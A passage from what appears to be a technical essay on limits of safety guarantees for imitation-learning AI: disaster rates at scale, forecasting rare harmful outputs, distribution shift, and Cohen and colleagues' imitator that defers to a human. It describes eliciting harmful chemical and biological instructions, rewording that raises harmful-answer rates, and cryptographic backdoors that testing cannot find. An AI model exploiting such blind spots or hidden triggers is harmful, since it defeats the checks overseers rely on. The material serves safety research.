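where $c(s,a)$ is the hidden penalty. The factor $c$ applies to the entire run, however long it is. Kosoy proved that the best policy of this kind needs to consult only the current state and time, and that a computer can find it in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the model.

The method requires the state to record whatever makes a situation dangerous, though the designer doesn't need to know which states are dangerous. In the ten-step theft, if the state records only which form is on the screen, the final transfer looks like any other payment, and the penalty can't depend on the nine steps that made it a theft. If the state also records that someone has changed the bank details and switched off the alerts, the limit covers the theft.

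### Ten million tasks a day

A company with one clerk, who handles 25,000 invoices a year, can expect a disaster about once in 40 years. Suppose copies of the imitator now handle ten million invoices a day, the workload of 100,000 clerks. Because expected numbers add across invoices, the expected number of disasters per day is ten million times the probability for one invoice. The table applies this calculation to the limits worked out earlier.

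| Limit for one invoice | Disasters per million invoices | Expected disasters per day |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own rate | 1 | 10 |
| Imitator trained on a million records, with one candidate exactly right | 50 | 500 |
| Quantilizer with $q=0.01$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| KL(imitator‖human) at most 0.01 | 1,572 | 15,720 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | 10,001 | 100,010 |

Even perfect copies of the clerk would together cause about ten disasters a day. They are no more dangerous than 100,000 real clerks would be, so the relative guarantee holds, but no company has ever had to survive that many disasters. To expect less than one disaster per year, the company would need a rate below one in 3.65 billion invoices. Showing with 95% confidence that the clerk is that careful would take a record of about 11 billion invoices without a disaster. Even if the clerk never caused a disaster, the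 training guarantee with a million candidates would need about 134 billion records.

The horizon-free result removes the dependence on the number of steps in a task, because each training record covers a whole task. But no record covers a whole day of ten million tasks, so the limit on total harm still grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The exception is when the rate of harm per task keeps falling, as it does for some learners that ask the human for help.

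Expected numbers of disasters can be added whether or not the disasters are related, but the total doesn't show how they cluster. Two systems that both average ten disasters a day can differ in how many happen at once.

- In one, disasters are independent. Almost every day has a few, and a day with more than 30 is extremely rare.
- In the other, a fraudster discovers a type of invoice that deceives the system, and sends it 10,000 times before anyone notices. This happens on one day in a thousand. On the other days there are no disasters.

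Identical copies make clustered losses more likely, because an invoice that deceives one copy will probably deceive them all. Among a hundred thousand human clerks, who differ in experience and suspicion, some would raise the alarm. If each disaster ruins a different small business, clustering doesn't change the average harm. If the copies all work for one bank that can absorb 30 losses in a day but not 10,000, only clustered losses can destroy it.

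The limit on the average still offers some protection. If the expected number of disasters is ten a day, the probability of 10,000 or more in one day can't exceed ten in 10,000, or one in a thousand. The fraudster's example reaches this limit exactly, so the rate per invoice alone can't give a tighter one. For independent clerks with the same average, the probability of such a day is practically zero. So the copies can match the clerks' disaster rate per invoice and still be vastly more likely to cause 10,000 disasters in a day.

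A guarantee about a whole day would need a measure of how close the imitator is to the demonstrator over that day. Suppose a day has 10,000,000 independent tasks, each with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Divergences of independent tasks add up, so the day's divergence is 100,000 nats, which is too large to rule out anything of interest. Likelihood ratios multiply, so a cap of 1.01 per task becomes $1.01^{10{,}000{,}000}$ for the day. A company would do better to limit the clustering of losses directly, for example with a rule that stops every copy after the first few losses.

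### Forecasting harm that tests have not yet shown

The company can test perhaps a thousand tasks before it launches ten million a day. If none of them ends in disaster, that shows only that the disaster rate is probably below three in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a way to learn more from the same tests. For each test query, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a small but nonzero elicitation probability can look safe when someone tries it once.

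If the $n$ queries in use have elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and the model responds once to each, the probability of at least one bad response is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest probability, $p$, likely to appear among $n$ queries. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set, assuming that $-\ln p$ falls as a power of $n$. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

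For instance, suppose the riskiest of 100 test invoices has a 0.005% chance of deceiving the imitator, so that $-\ln p$ is about 10, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.03% chance, so that $-\ln p$ is about 8. Each tenfold increase in the number of invoices then multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.8. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 invoices is $8\times0.8^2=5.1$, or a probability of 0.6%. For ten million invoices, the forecast probability is 3.8%, more than 100 times the highest in the tests.

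To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all aimed at getting instructions for making it. In most tests, they measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They fitted the forecasts to small samples and compared them with results from samples of up to 90,000 queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the riskiest query were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

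Measuring one sentence takes little compute but misses other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each query and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. Another set of tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

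A factor of ten is good accuracy for an event that nobody has yet seen, but for the clerk's company it is the difference between ten disasters a day and a hundred. The forecasts are also less secure than the theorems, because they depend on ten data points and an assumed shape for the tail. Jones and colleagues tested them on increases in scale of at most a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test invoices to ten million is a ten-thousandfold increase. The forecasts also assume that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, but a fraudster who finds an invoice that works will send more like it.

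## Does a small average error limit behaviour in the worst situation?

Jones and colleagues note that data from a small public trial can partly correct a mismatch between test queries and real ones, but not a mismatch that develops later. Guarantees from training have a similar weakness, because training lowers the imitator's average error over the contexts in the records. An imitator trained on a clerk's records can have a very low average error and still mishandle one kind of invoice every time.

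For simplicity, let a context $x$ be an incoming invoice, and let $e(x)$ be the KL divergence from the clerk's distribution over ways of handling it to the imitator's. A "small error" can mean three things.

- *Small on average over the training records.* Ordinary training aims for this.
- *Small on average over the invoices that arrive in use.* The company's losses depend on this.
- *Small for every possible invoice.* The company needs this if a fraudster chooses the invoices.

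### What a one-in-a-million context can hide

Suppose the average error over the records is 0.001 nats and the clerk never causes a disaster. If all the error comes from one kind of invoice, the divergence $k$ on those invoices is 0.001 divided by their share of the records. The earlier limit $m\le 1-e^{-k}$ then gives the highest possible disaster rate on them.

| How common the invoice is | Divergence allowed there | Worst disaster rate there | Chance that 100,000 random tests miss it |
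|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 nats | 9.5% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 nat | 63% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 nats | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 nats | practically 100% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 nats | practically 100% | 90% |

A limit of 1,000 nats doesn't constrain the imitator. Putting the imitator first in the divergence doesn't help much. If the clerk has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any invoice, an imitator that always causes one on a particular invoice has a divergence of only 13.8 nats on that invoice. An average of 0.001 nats allows this on 72 invoices in every million.

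As long as invoices keep arriving in the same proportions as in the records, the rare invoice can add at most one disaster per million invoices, but it becomes dangerous if it starts arriving often.

Random tests are a poor way to find the worst-case invoice. The company would need about three million test invoices for a 95% chance of including it, and the imitator may still handle it safely on a single try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

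Testers can now measure rare behaviour in a *given* context much more efficiently. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights so that it produces the rare event more often, then correct the count for the change. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, and for the rarest events in one set of tests their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. *BEAVER* (2025) computes proven bounds on a model's behaviour for each prompt, but its conclusions about a whole distribution of prompts are statistical, because they rest on a sample of 300 prompts per task. With either method, testers must still supply the right prompt.

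### When the contexts in use differ from the records

Let $f_{\text{train}}(x)$ be an invoice's share of the records and $f_{\text{use}}(x)$ its share of the invoices in use. Suppose no invoice is more than $C$ times as common in use as in the records. Then

$$\sum_x f_{\text{use}}(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x \frac{f_{\text{use}}(x)}{f_{\text{train}}(x)}\,f_{\text{train}}(x)\,e(x)\;\le\; C\sum_x f_{\text{train}}(x)\,e(x).$$

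The average error therefore grows by at most a factor of $C$, the *concentration factor*. The proof is the same as the quantilizer proof, with contexts in place of actions, and it works for any nonnegative measure of error. The average grows by the full factor if all the error lies in the contexts that become $C$ times as common.

For example, suppose foreign invoices make up 1% of the records, and the company then expands abroad until they make up 30%. If the mix within the foreign and domestic groups stays the same, $C$ is 30 and an average error of 0.001 nats can rise to 0.03. But if the expansion brings even one kind of invoice that never appeared in the records, $C$ is infinite. $C$ can also grow quickly with the length of the context. If a context consists of ten independent emails, and some kinds of email are twice as common in use as in the records, $C$ can reach $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

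Some certificates avoid the problem by assuming that nothing changes, so that $C$ is 1. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that check another model's output. The certificate holds only if the other model's weights, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same after certification. The prompts may include attacks, but only in the proportions the certifiers sampled.

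The imitator's actions can also change the situations it encounters. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. In the recorded driving, the driver's previous action nearly always predicts the next one, so a system that repeats its previous action scores well. When that system brakes once by mistake on the road, it keeps braking because its previous action was to brake.

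They prove a limit that uses $C$, now for the situations the imitator reaches compared with those the human reached. With $T$, $\varepsilon$ and $u$ as in the earlier bounds, and $\varepsilon$ measured in the human's situations, the imitator's expected cost exceeds the human's by at most

$$\min\left(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon\right).$$

For a drive of 100 steps, with one wrong choice in 1,000 and $u=1$, a $C$ of 5 lowers the limit on added cost from 10 to 0.5. A $C$ of 100 or more leaves the limit at 10. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on common benchmarks, because the learner could match the demonstrator's policy there. Good scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about harder cases.

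For a single harm event, the earlier limit of $T\varepsilon$ on the added probability of disaster already accounts for the imitator's own drift, so it doesn't need the factor $C$. If the tasks themselves change, the limit must be multiplied by $C$. After the expansion abroad, it rises from 2,000 to 60,000 extra disasters per million invoices.

The same arithmetic applies to groups. If a group makes up a share $\delta$ of the records, the average error within it is at most $1/\delta$ times the overall average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts each patient's response to a drug with a range. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none under the age of 25. Making them right for 99.5% of all patients would guarantee that they are right for at least 95% of any group containing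 a tenth of the patients, but the ranges would be much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better when the groups can be chosen arbitrarily and nothing is known about the distribution of patients.

A guarantee for each individual is even harder to get. If patients' features vary continuously, any method that gives this guarantee for every distribution must make trivial predictions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes this as a fundamental limit. Invoices do not vary continuously, but nearly every long text is new, so a company that assumes nothing about the clerk faces much the same problem. It can get a more useful guarantee for groups it names in advance, such as new suppliers or payments above £100,000, if it has enough records of each.

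### When a fraudster chooses the context

A fraudster who finds the one-in-a-million invoice can send only that invoice. $C$ is then a million, and the average error in use is 1,000 nats. If the invoice never occurred in the records, the bound is infinite.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies yes-or-no classification with arbitrary new inputs, assuming that one of the learner's candidate rules is exactly right. It shows that the learner must be able to decline some inputs, since otherwise an adversary can keep presenting any input the learner gets wrong. The learner must also see the new inputs, without their correct answers, before it decides which to decline.

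1. Train a classifier on the labelled records.
2. Search for another candidate that agrees with it on the records but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Decline the inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such candidate remains.

Ten thousand nearly identical invoices may each look normal but are suspicious together, and this method can detect that. The company would have to hold payments until it had collected a batch.

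The guarantee limits only the *share* of errors among the new inputs, so one disastrous payment can still get through. For a candidate set of complexity $d$ and $n$ records, the error falls roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of the usual $d/n$. With $d=100$ and a million records, that is about 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the slower rate is provably unavoidable. There is also no absolute limit on how many new inputs the learner declines, so an adversary may be able to stop the office's work.

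Testing can't replace such a method when the adversary trained the system. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can secretly alter any classifier's behaviour on some inputs. Anyone without a secret key then can't feasibly find even one of those inputs by querying the classifier. This result doesn't imply that ordinary training produces hidden behaviour, but random tests would also miss an internal agent that acts only in a rare enough context.

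### What a guarantee in every context requires

Three kinds of assumption can make good behaviour on the records guarantee good behaviour in every context. Each is plausible for some small tasks but hard to satisfy for a general language model.

If the set of contexts is finite and each makes up at least a share $s$ of the records, the error in any one context is at most $1/s$ times the average. An office with 1,000 equally common forms can therefore keep the divergence on each form below 0.01 nats by keeping the average below 0.00001. The bound weakens as the number of contexts grows. For a robot hand whose position and orientation take seven numbers, dividing each number into ten intervals gives ten million cells, and dividing each into 100 gives $10^{14}$, without counting what its camera sees. Language has far more possible contexts. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of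 50,257 tokens, and Yang and colleagues note that this allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of only ten tokens.

**Smoothness.** Suppose the error is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between contexts. If every context is within a distance $r$ of one where the error is at most $e_0$, then the error is at most $e_0+Lr$ everywhere. This assumption concerns the human as well as the imitator. Like the earlier assumption that a mentor's answer for one input is nearly right for similar ones, it can fail when two contexts differ by a single digit of an account number.

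Language models aren't reliably smooth either. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention, the operation by which most language models combine information from different tokens, has no finite $L$ when its inputs are unbounded. For bounded inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a local limit on $L$ that grows with the square root of the text's length, so the limit for 10,000 tokens is 10 times the limit for 100. Measured growth on ordinary text was slower, at about the fourth root, but inputs designed to reach the square-root rate did so. The limits of successive layers also multiply.

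Smoothness in meaning matters more than smoothness in a network's internal numbers, but the evidence for it is less reassuring. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports how harmless rewording changes the probability of a harmful answer, using 25 paraphrases of each harmful request. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was $5\times10^{-12}$. For the worst paraphrase, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, it was 0.0015, or 300 million times as high. The first estimate is far too small to check by plain sampling, and the second is the highest of 25. But shifts of several orders of magnitude were common, so a good result on one wording is little evidence about another.

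Smoothness is a more natural assumption for robots, since they move through physical space, but it is not enough on its own. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even when it holds.

Suppose the clerk pays every invoice below some fixed amount and refuses the rest. The company knows this but not the amount, so its set of candidate rules includes the correct one. If the records show a payment at £900 and a refusal at £1,100, every candidate that fits them pays invoices of £900 or less and refuses those of £1,100 or more. The system can safely act on those invoices, whoever chose them, and refer the ones in between to the clerk.

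Such a guarantee needs both a correct set and agreement among the candidates that fit the records. If two candidates differ only on an invoice that occurs once in a million, a million records will fail to distinguish them 37% of the time. A set rich enough to contain a person's whole way of writing will include many candidates that fit the records but disagree about a new context, so the system would have to defer often. (Consensus sampling uses agreement among several models in a similar way to obtain a guarantee for each prompt.) A slightly wrong set also weakens the guarantee. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues show that if the best candidate errs on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt\eta$, which is roughly one in a thousand when $\eta$ is one in a million.

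### Guarantees for a region or for the training states

Roboticists have proposed guarantees for a limited set of situations. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, map a region in which a robot arm's learned policy should perform at its best. They generate arm positions near those in the demonstrations and create the image the arm's camera would capture from each. A position belongs to the region if the goal is visible and the image is similar to those in the demonstrations, as measured by the policy's own vision network. When the arm nears the edge of the region, a second controller changes the policy's action as little as possible to keep the arm inside.

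This *execution guarantee* assumes that no new obstacle hides the goal, that the robot can move in any direction, and that the function defining the region is Lipschitz. The method also assumes that a policy which can see and recognise the goal will reach it. The guarantee is that the policy will achieve its best attainable success rate, not that it will never cause harm. In tests with a real arm that sorted sweets, the second controller raised the success rate from 50–70% to 82–87%, so the robot still failed about one time in seven. When unfamiliar starting positions were combined with distracting objects, one policy improved from 42% to 84%.

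Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, alternate a step of ordinary imitation with several steps that move the network's actions toward the nearest safe ones. They prove that, under stated conditions, the network's actions in the training states come ever closer to satisfying the safety constraints. The theorem doesn't cover other states.

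Cao and Borrelli tested their method on a simulated racing car. Plain imitation broke the safety limits in 15.3% of runs, and the new method did so in 1.0%, with practically the same lap times. The theorem doesn't explain this improvement, because its conditions fail in racing, where few states need a correction. The gain came from the training data. They trained with DAgger, which collects data from the learner's own runs, so a safer learner produced different records. A plain imitator trained from scratch on records from a close variant of their method broke the limits in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 when it was trained on records from plain imitation.

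Cao and Borrelli also gave the expert a filter that replaced unsafe actions, after which the expert never broke the limits. A plain imitator trained on this expert still broke them in 24 of 360 runs. They therefore consider it sensible to keep a filter that checks the trained network's actions while it drives.

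## Can an imitator stay safe while it is still learning?

An imitator that hands uncertain decisions back to the human doesn't need the list of forbidden actions that a filter checking every action would need. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, develops this idea for an environment that never resets. The imitator begins with no knowledge of the human, acts in the real world from its first step, and learns as it goes.

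Earlier theory assumed that the learner could practise in repeated episodes. This is possible for a self-driving system if the car is replaced after every crash, but a company can't restart its relationship with a client whom the system has offended. Cohen and colleagues don't require the world or the human to settle into a pattern. They assume realizability, meaning that the human's policy is among the candidates, and their strongest theorems also require fairness, meaning that an action has the same effect whoever takes it.

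### How the imitator decides whether to act or ask

The imitator needs a finite or countable set of candidate policies, each with a *prior weight*, and the weights must add up to 1. It then follows five steps.

1. Whenever the human acts, multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged.
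2. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep a candidate if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The candidates that remain are the *top set*, which has at most $1/\alpha$ members.
3. Give each action the *lowest* probability that any candidate in the top set gives it.
4. Take each action with that probability.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, $\theta$, query the human, who then acts.

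The third step adapts an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes a reward-seeking agent that judges its plans by the more pessimistic of its plausible world models.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 and three candidates for the payments clerk's policy are in the top set. A fourth, with a weight of 0.0005, has fallen below the threshold.

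| Action | Candidate A (weight 60%) | Candidate B (30%) | Candidate C (9.95%) | Imitator acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Phone the supplier | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Refuse | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Send the reserve to a new account | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The imitator queries the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.22. It never sends the reserve on its own initiative, because A and B both rule that out. A learner that averaged the three candidates by weight would send the reserve on about one such invoice in a thousand, even if the real clerk never would.

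### Why safety carries over

Let $h(a)$ be the human's probability of action $a$ and $\ell(a)$ the lowest probability in the top set. The action can happen in two ways. The imitator may choose it alone, or it may query the human, who then chooses it. Its total probability is therefore

$$m(a)=\ell(a)+\theta\,h(a).$$

If the human's true policy is in the top set, then $\ell(a)\le h(a)$, and so

$$m(a)\le(1+\theta)\,h(a).$$

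If candidate A is the clerk's true policy, the office phones the supplier on 9.76% of these invoices instead of 8%, which is 1.22 times as often, and never sends the reserve.

This is a cap on the likelihood ratio, the measure that limits rare harm best. It holds in every context, including new ones, because the proof doesn't depend on how common a context is. Suppose two candidates differ only on one invoice in a million. Ordinary training might settle on either, but here both remain in the top set. If they differ strongly on that invoice, the imitator is likely to ask the demonstrator when it arrives.

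Since $\theta$ can't exceed 1, the imitator at most doubles the probability of any single action. When each invoice causes its own harm, the expected number of disasters is therefore at most twice the clerk's. When harm depends on a combination of steps, the factors multiply, as they do for a quantilizer, and over $t$ steps the likelihood ratio of a course of events can reach

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}(1+\theta_k)\;\le\;e^{\theta_1+\dots+\theta_t}.$$

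The limit on harm over a long run therefore depends on how quickly the queries die away.

### Keeping the truth in the top set

None of this protects the company if the clerk's true policy drops out of the top set. Only queries change the weights, so if a wrong candidate is ever alone in the top set, there is no disagreement to trigger another query, and the true policy can never return.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. As long as its current weight $v$ is above $\alpha$, the policy is in the top set, because the combined weight in the second step of the algorithm can't exceed 1. The proof tracks $1/v$, which starts at $1/w$ and would have to reach $1/\alpha$ before the policy could leave the top set.

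Let $v_\pi$ be the weight of candidate $\pi$. If the human takes action $a$, Bayes' rule changes $1/v$ to $\sum_\pi v_\pi\,\pi(a)\,/\,(v\,h(a))$. Averaged over the human's choices, this is

$$\sum_{a:\,h(a)>0} h(a)\,\frac{\sum_\pi v_\pi\,\pi(a)}{v\,h(a)}\;\le\;\frac1v\sum_\pi v_\pi\sum_a\pi(a)\;=\;\frac1v.$$

So $1/v$ never rises on average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price starts at $1/w$, it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha/w$, because otherwise an investor could make money on average by buying at $1/w$ and planning to sell at $1/\alpha$. The paper also shows that this bound is tight.

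With $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the true policy stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least 99%. The safety theorems don't cover runs in which it drops out, so the upper bound on the total probability of a disaster can't fall below 1%, even if the clerk would never cause one. Lowering that 1% to one in a million would require $\alpha=10^{-7}$, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more queries.

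### How fast the queries die away

Let $A$ be the number of possible actions, and define

$$s=\frac{A}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The main theorem on queries is that the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time is at most $s$.

The proof begins with a learner that sees every human action. For any $n$, the weighted average of its top $n$ candidates converges to the truth, with a total expected squared error of at most $6/w+3$. The averages of the top $n$ and top $n-1$ candidates determine the $n$th candidate's prediction. Since that candidate may hold only a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight, recovering its prediction can magnify the errors by up to $1/\alpha$. Squaring the errors makes this factor $1/\alpha^2$, and summing over up to $1/\alpha$ candidates makes it $1/\alpha^3$. The total squared disagreement in the top set is therefore finite.

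The imitator sees the human act only when it asks, which happens with probability $\theta$. The proof can therefore bound the sum of $\theta\times\theta^2$, but not the sum of $\theta^2$. Cohen and colleagues say they found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether the dependence on $\alpha$ can be improved.

Even if the cubed query probabilities have a finite sum, the imitator may query infinitely often, but its queries become increasingly rare. The expected number in the first $t$ steps is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$. As long as the true policy stays in the top set, the imitator's probabilities of taking each action without querying also converge to the human's action probabilities, because the gaps add up to at most the query probability $\theta$.

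If the true policy stays in the top set, the same reasoning bounds KL(imitator‖human) over the whole run. The bound grows in proportion to $t^{2/3}$, so the average divergence per step goes to zero.

### What the limit on unlikely events is worth

The last theorem concerns any harm event in the first $t$ steps. Let $p$ be its probability if the human had acted the whole time. Let $m$ be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy remains in the top set. The proof arrives at

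$$m\,e^{-(t^2s/m)^{1/3}}\;\le\;p,$$

so $m$ must go to zero with $p$, though very slowly. The query theorem limits the number of queries on average, but the harmful runs might be the very ones in which the imitator asks far more than average. The rarer the harm, the more unusual those runs could be.

Take two actions, $w=0.1$, $\alpha=0.001$ and a run of 1,000 steps. Then $s=2\times10^9\times252$, or about $5\times10^{11}$, and the cube root of $t^2s$ is about 796,000. The theorem limits the imitator's probability to something below 1 only if

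$$p<e^{-796{,}000}\approx10^{-346{,}000}.$$

No real event is known to be that unlikely, and no record could show that one is.

For a run this short, a cruder argument gives a much tighter bound. Each step at most doubles an action's probability, so $m$ is at most $2^{1000}p$, which falls below 1 once $p$ is below about $10^{-301}$. Judged by how small $p$ must be for the bound to fall below 1, the theorem beats the doubling argument only in runs of more than about 1.5 trillion steps. The other theorems are just as loose here. The bound on queries is so high that the imitator could ask at every one of the first 504 billion steps without exceeding it. The bound on KL over 1,000 steps is 812,000 nats, while the doubling argument gives about 693.

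The value of these theorems is therefore mainly qualitative. They prove that a learner with no chance to practise can approach a human's behaviour, need the human less and less, and keep sufficiently unlikely events unlikely throughout. For a company that wants a numerical bound, the cap of $1+\theta$ on each action is more useful than the theorems about whole runs.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small simulated problem in which the demonstrator, a travel agency employee, chooses restaurants for three clients. Each time, she decides whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic look. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the employee always gets these probabilities right. The imitator has to learn 12 probabilities, each with three possible values, so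 there are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ candidate policies.

A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. A single missing feature is enough to make the client quit if the client always wants that feature.

With $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$, the imitator ran for $2^{15}$ (32,768) steps on each of 20 random seeds. It made about 487 queries to the employee per run, and no client ever quit. A client needs a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the queries covered roughly 4% of the recommendations.

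In one run, the weights had largely settled by step 1,000 on a policy that gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22. Because $\alpha$ was so small, the top set still contained candidates that gave that combination probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator used 0.11 and assigned the remaining probability to querying the demonstrator.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can make far fewer queries than its theorem allows. If all candidates start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, which doesn't restrict a run of 32,768 steps. But even knowing the true number of queries would not make the limit on unlikely events useful. The query probabilities add up to about 487 on average, so the factor for a whole run could be as high as $e^{487}$, or about $10^{211}$.

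The test was also easy, because the employee's policy was certain to be among the candidates and a computer could track all of them, since each feature is independent of the others. Twenty runs without losing a client show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14%.

### Choosing α without knowing the human

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, the prior weight of the human's true policy. But the designer doesn't know which policy that is, or imitation would be unnecessary, and they say they can't offer general guidance on estimating $w$. The table shows why this matters, using an example with two actions and $w=0.1$.

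| $\alpha$ | Highest chance that the true policy drops out | Steps during which the theorem allows constant queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 504 million |
| 0.001 | 1% | 504 billion |
| $10^{-7}$ | 1 in a million | $5\times10^{23}$ |

If $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of $w$, then $s$ grows as the fourth power of $1/w$. This is a serious problem for a large set of candidates. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all programs that choose their actions in linear time, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of length. Each extra bit then multiplies $s$ by 16. If the shortest program that matches the clerk is 1,000 bits long, $w$ is about $10^{-301}$ and $s$ is more than $10^{1{,}200}$.

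A proposed partial remedy is to let the human act for the first $N$ steps and treat the resulting weights as the new prior. If candidates with half the weight confidently predict one action and the rest confidently predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the true policy's weight. A thousand such observations could make up for a prior of $10^{-301}$. In the worst case, though, each step rules out only one of very many similar candidates, and the true policy's weight hardly changes. There is a separate dispute over whether some candidates could imitate the human deceptively and how many queries it would take to expose them.

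### When the human is not among the candidates

Every theorem above depends on realizability. The inequality $\ell(a)\le h(a)$ holds because the imitator takes the minimum over a set of policies that includes the human's own. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many contexts. A very large set of candidates makes the assumption more plausible, but it also lowers $w$, which weakens the guarantee.

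Without realizability, the candidates in the top set can agree and still be wrong. If the clerk recognises forgeries by the caller's voice and no candidate can represent that, they may all assign a high probability to the clerk paying. The imitator then pays without asking, so it never receives the evidence that would correct it.

More records don't necessarily help. When the examples are independent and no candidate is right, the weights concentrate on the candidates with the lowest KL divergence from the truth, as Bengio and colleagues note. Ordinary training reduces the same divergence, KL(human‖candidate), so the imitator could make the same mistake as in the earlier example of two imperfect candidates. With enough records, the top set would contain only the candidate that causes 600 disasters per million invoices, instead of the one that causes at most one per million, and the imitator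 would stop asking.

Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the *best* approximation to the human in the set is safe. They leave this to future research, and the example suggests that it depends on what "best" means. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) studies learners that query an expert, without assuming that any candidate matches the expert. No one has yet extended the limit on unlikely events to this setting.

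### Attempts to build something that runs

With linear-time programs as candidates, a computer could run the imitator in principle, but there are too many programs to do so in practice. In their 2024 work on reward-seeking agents, Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as a base policy but call it intractable, and say that a workable approximation may need new ideas. A natural substitute for the top set is an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately on the same records. Cohen and colleagues regard this as possibly a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important kind of plausible policy. If all the networks share a blind spot, none of them will trigger a query.

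Bengio and colleagues instead use the same top set in a guardrail. Their candidates are theories of the world, and the guardrail blocks an action if any theory in the top set gives that action too high a probability of causing harm. They tested it on an agent choosing among ten actions, where any reward above a threshold set off an explosion that ended the episode. With only 1,024 possible theories, they could calculate the top set exactly.

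The guardrail rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was close to 0. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories by weight, so the extra caution brought no clear gain. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the weights, and list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

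*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that does run on today's models. It combines $k$ existing models and assumes that $s$ of them are safe, but does not require knowing which ones.

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
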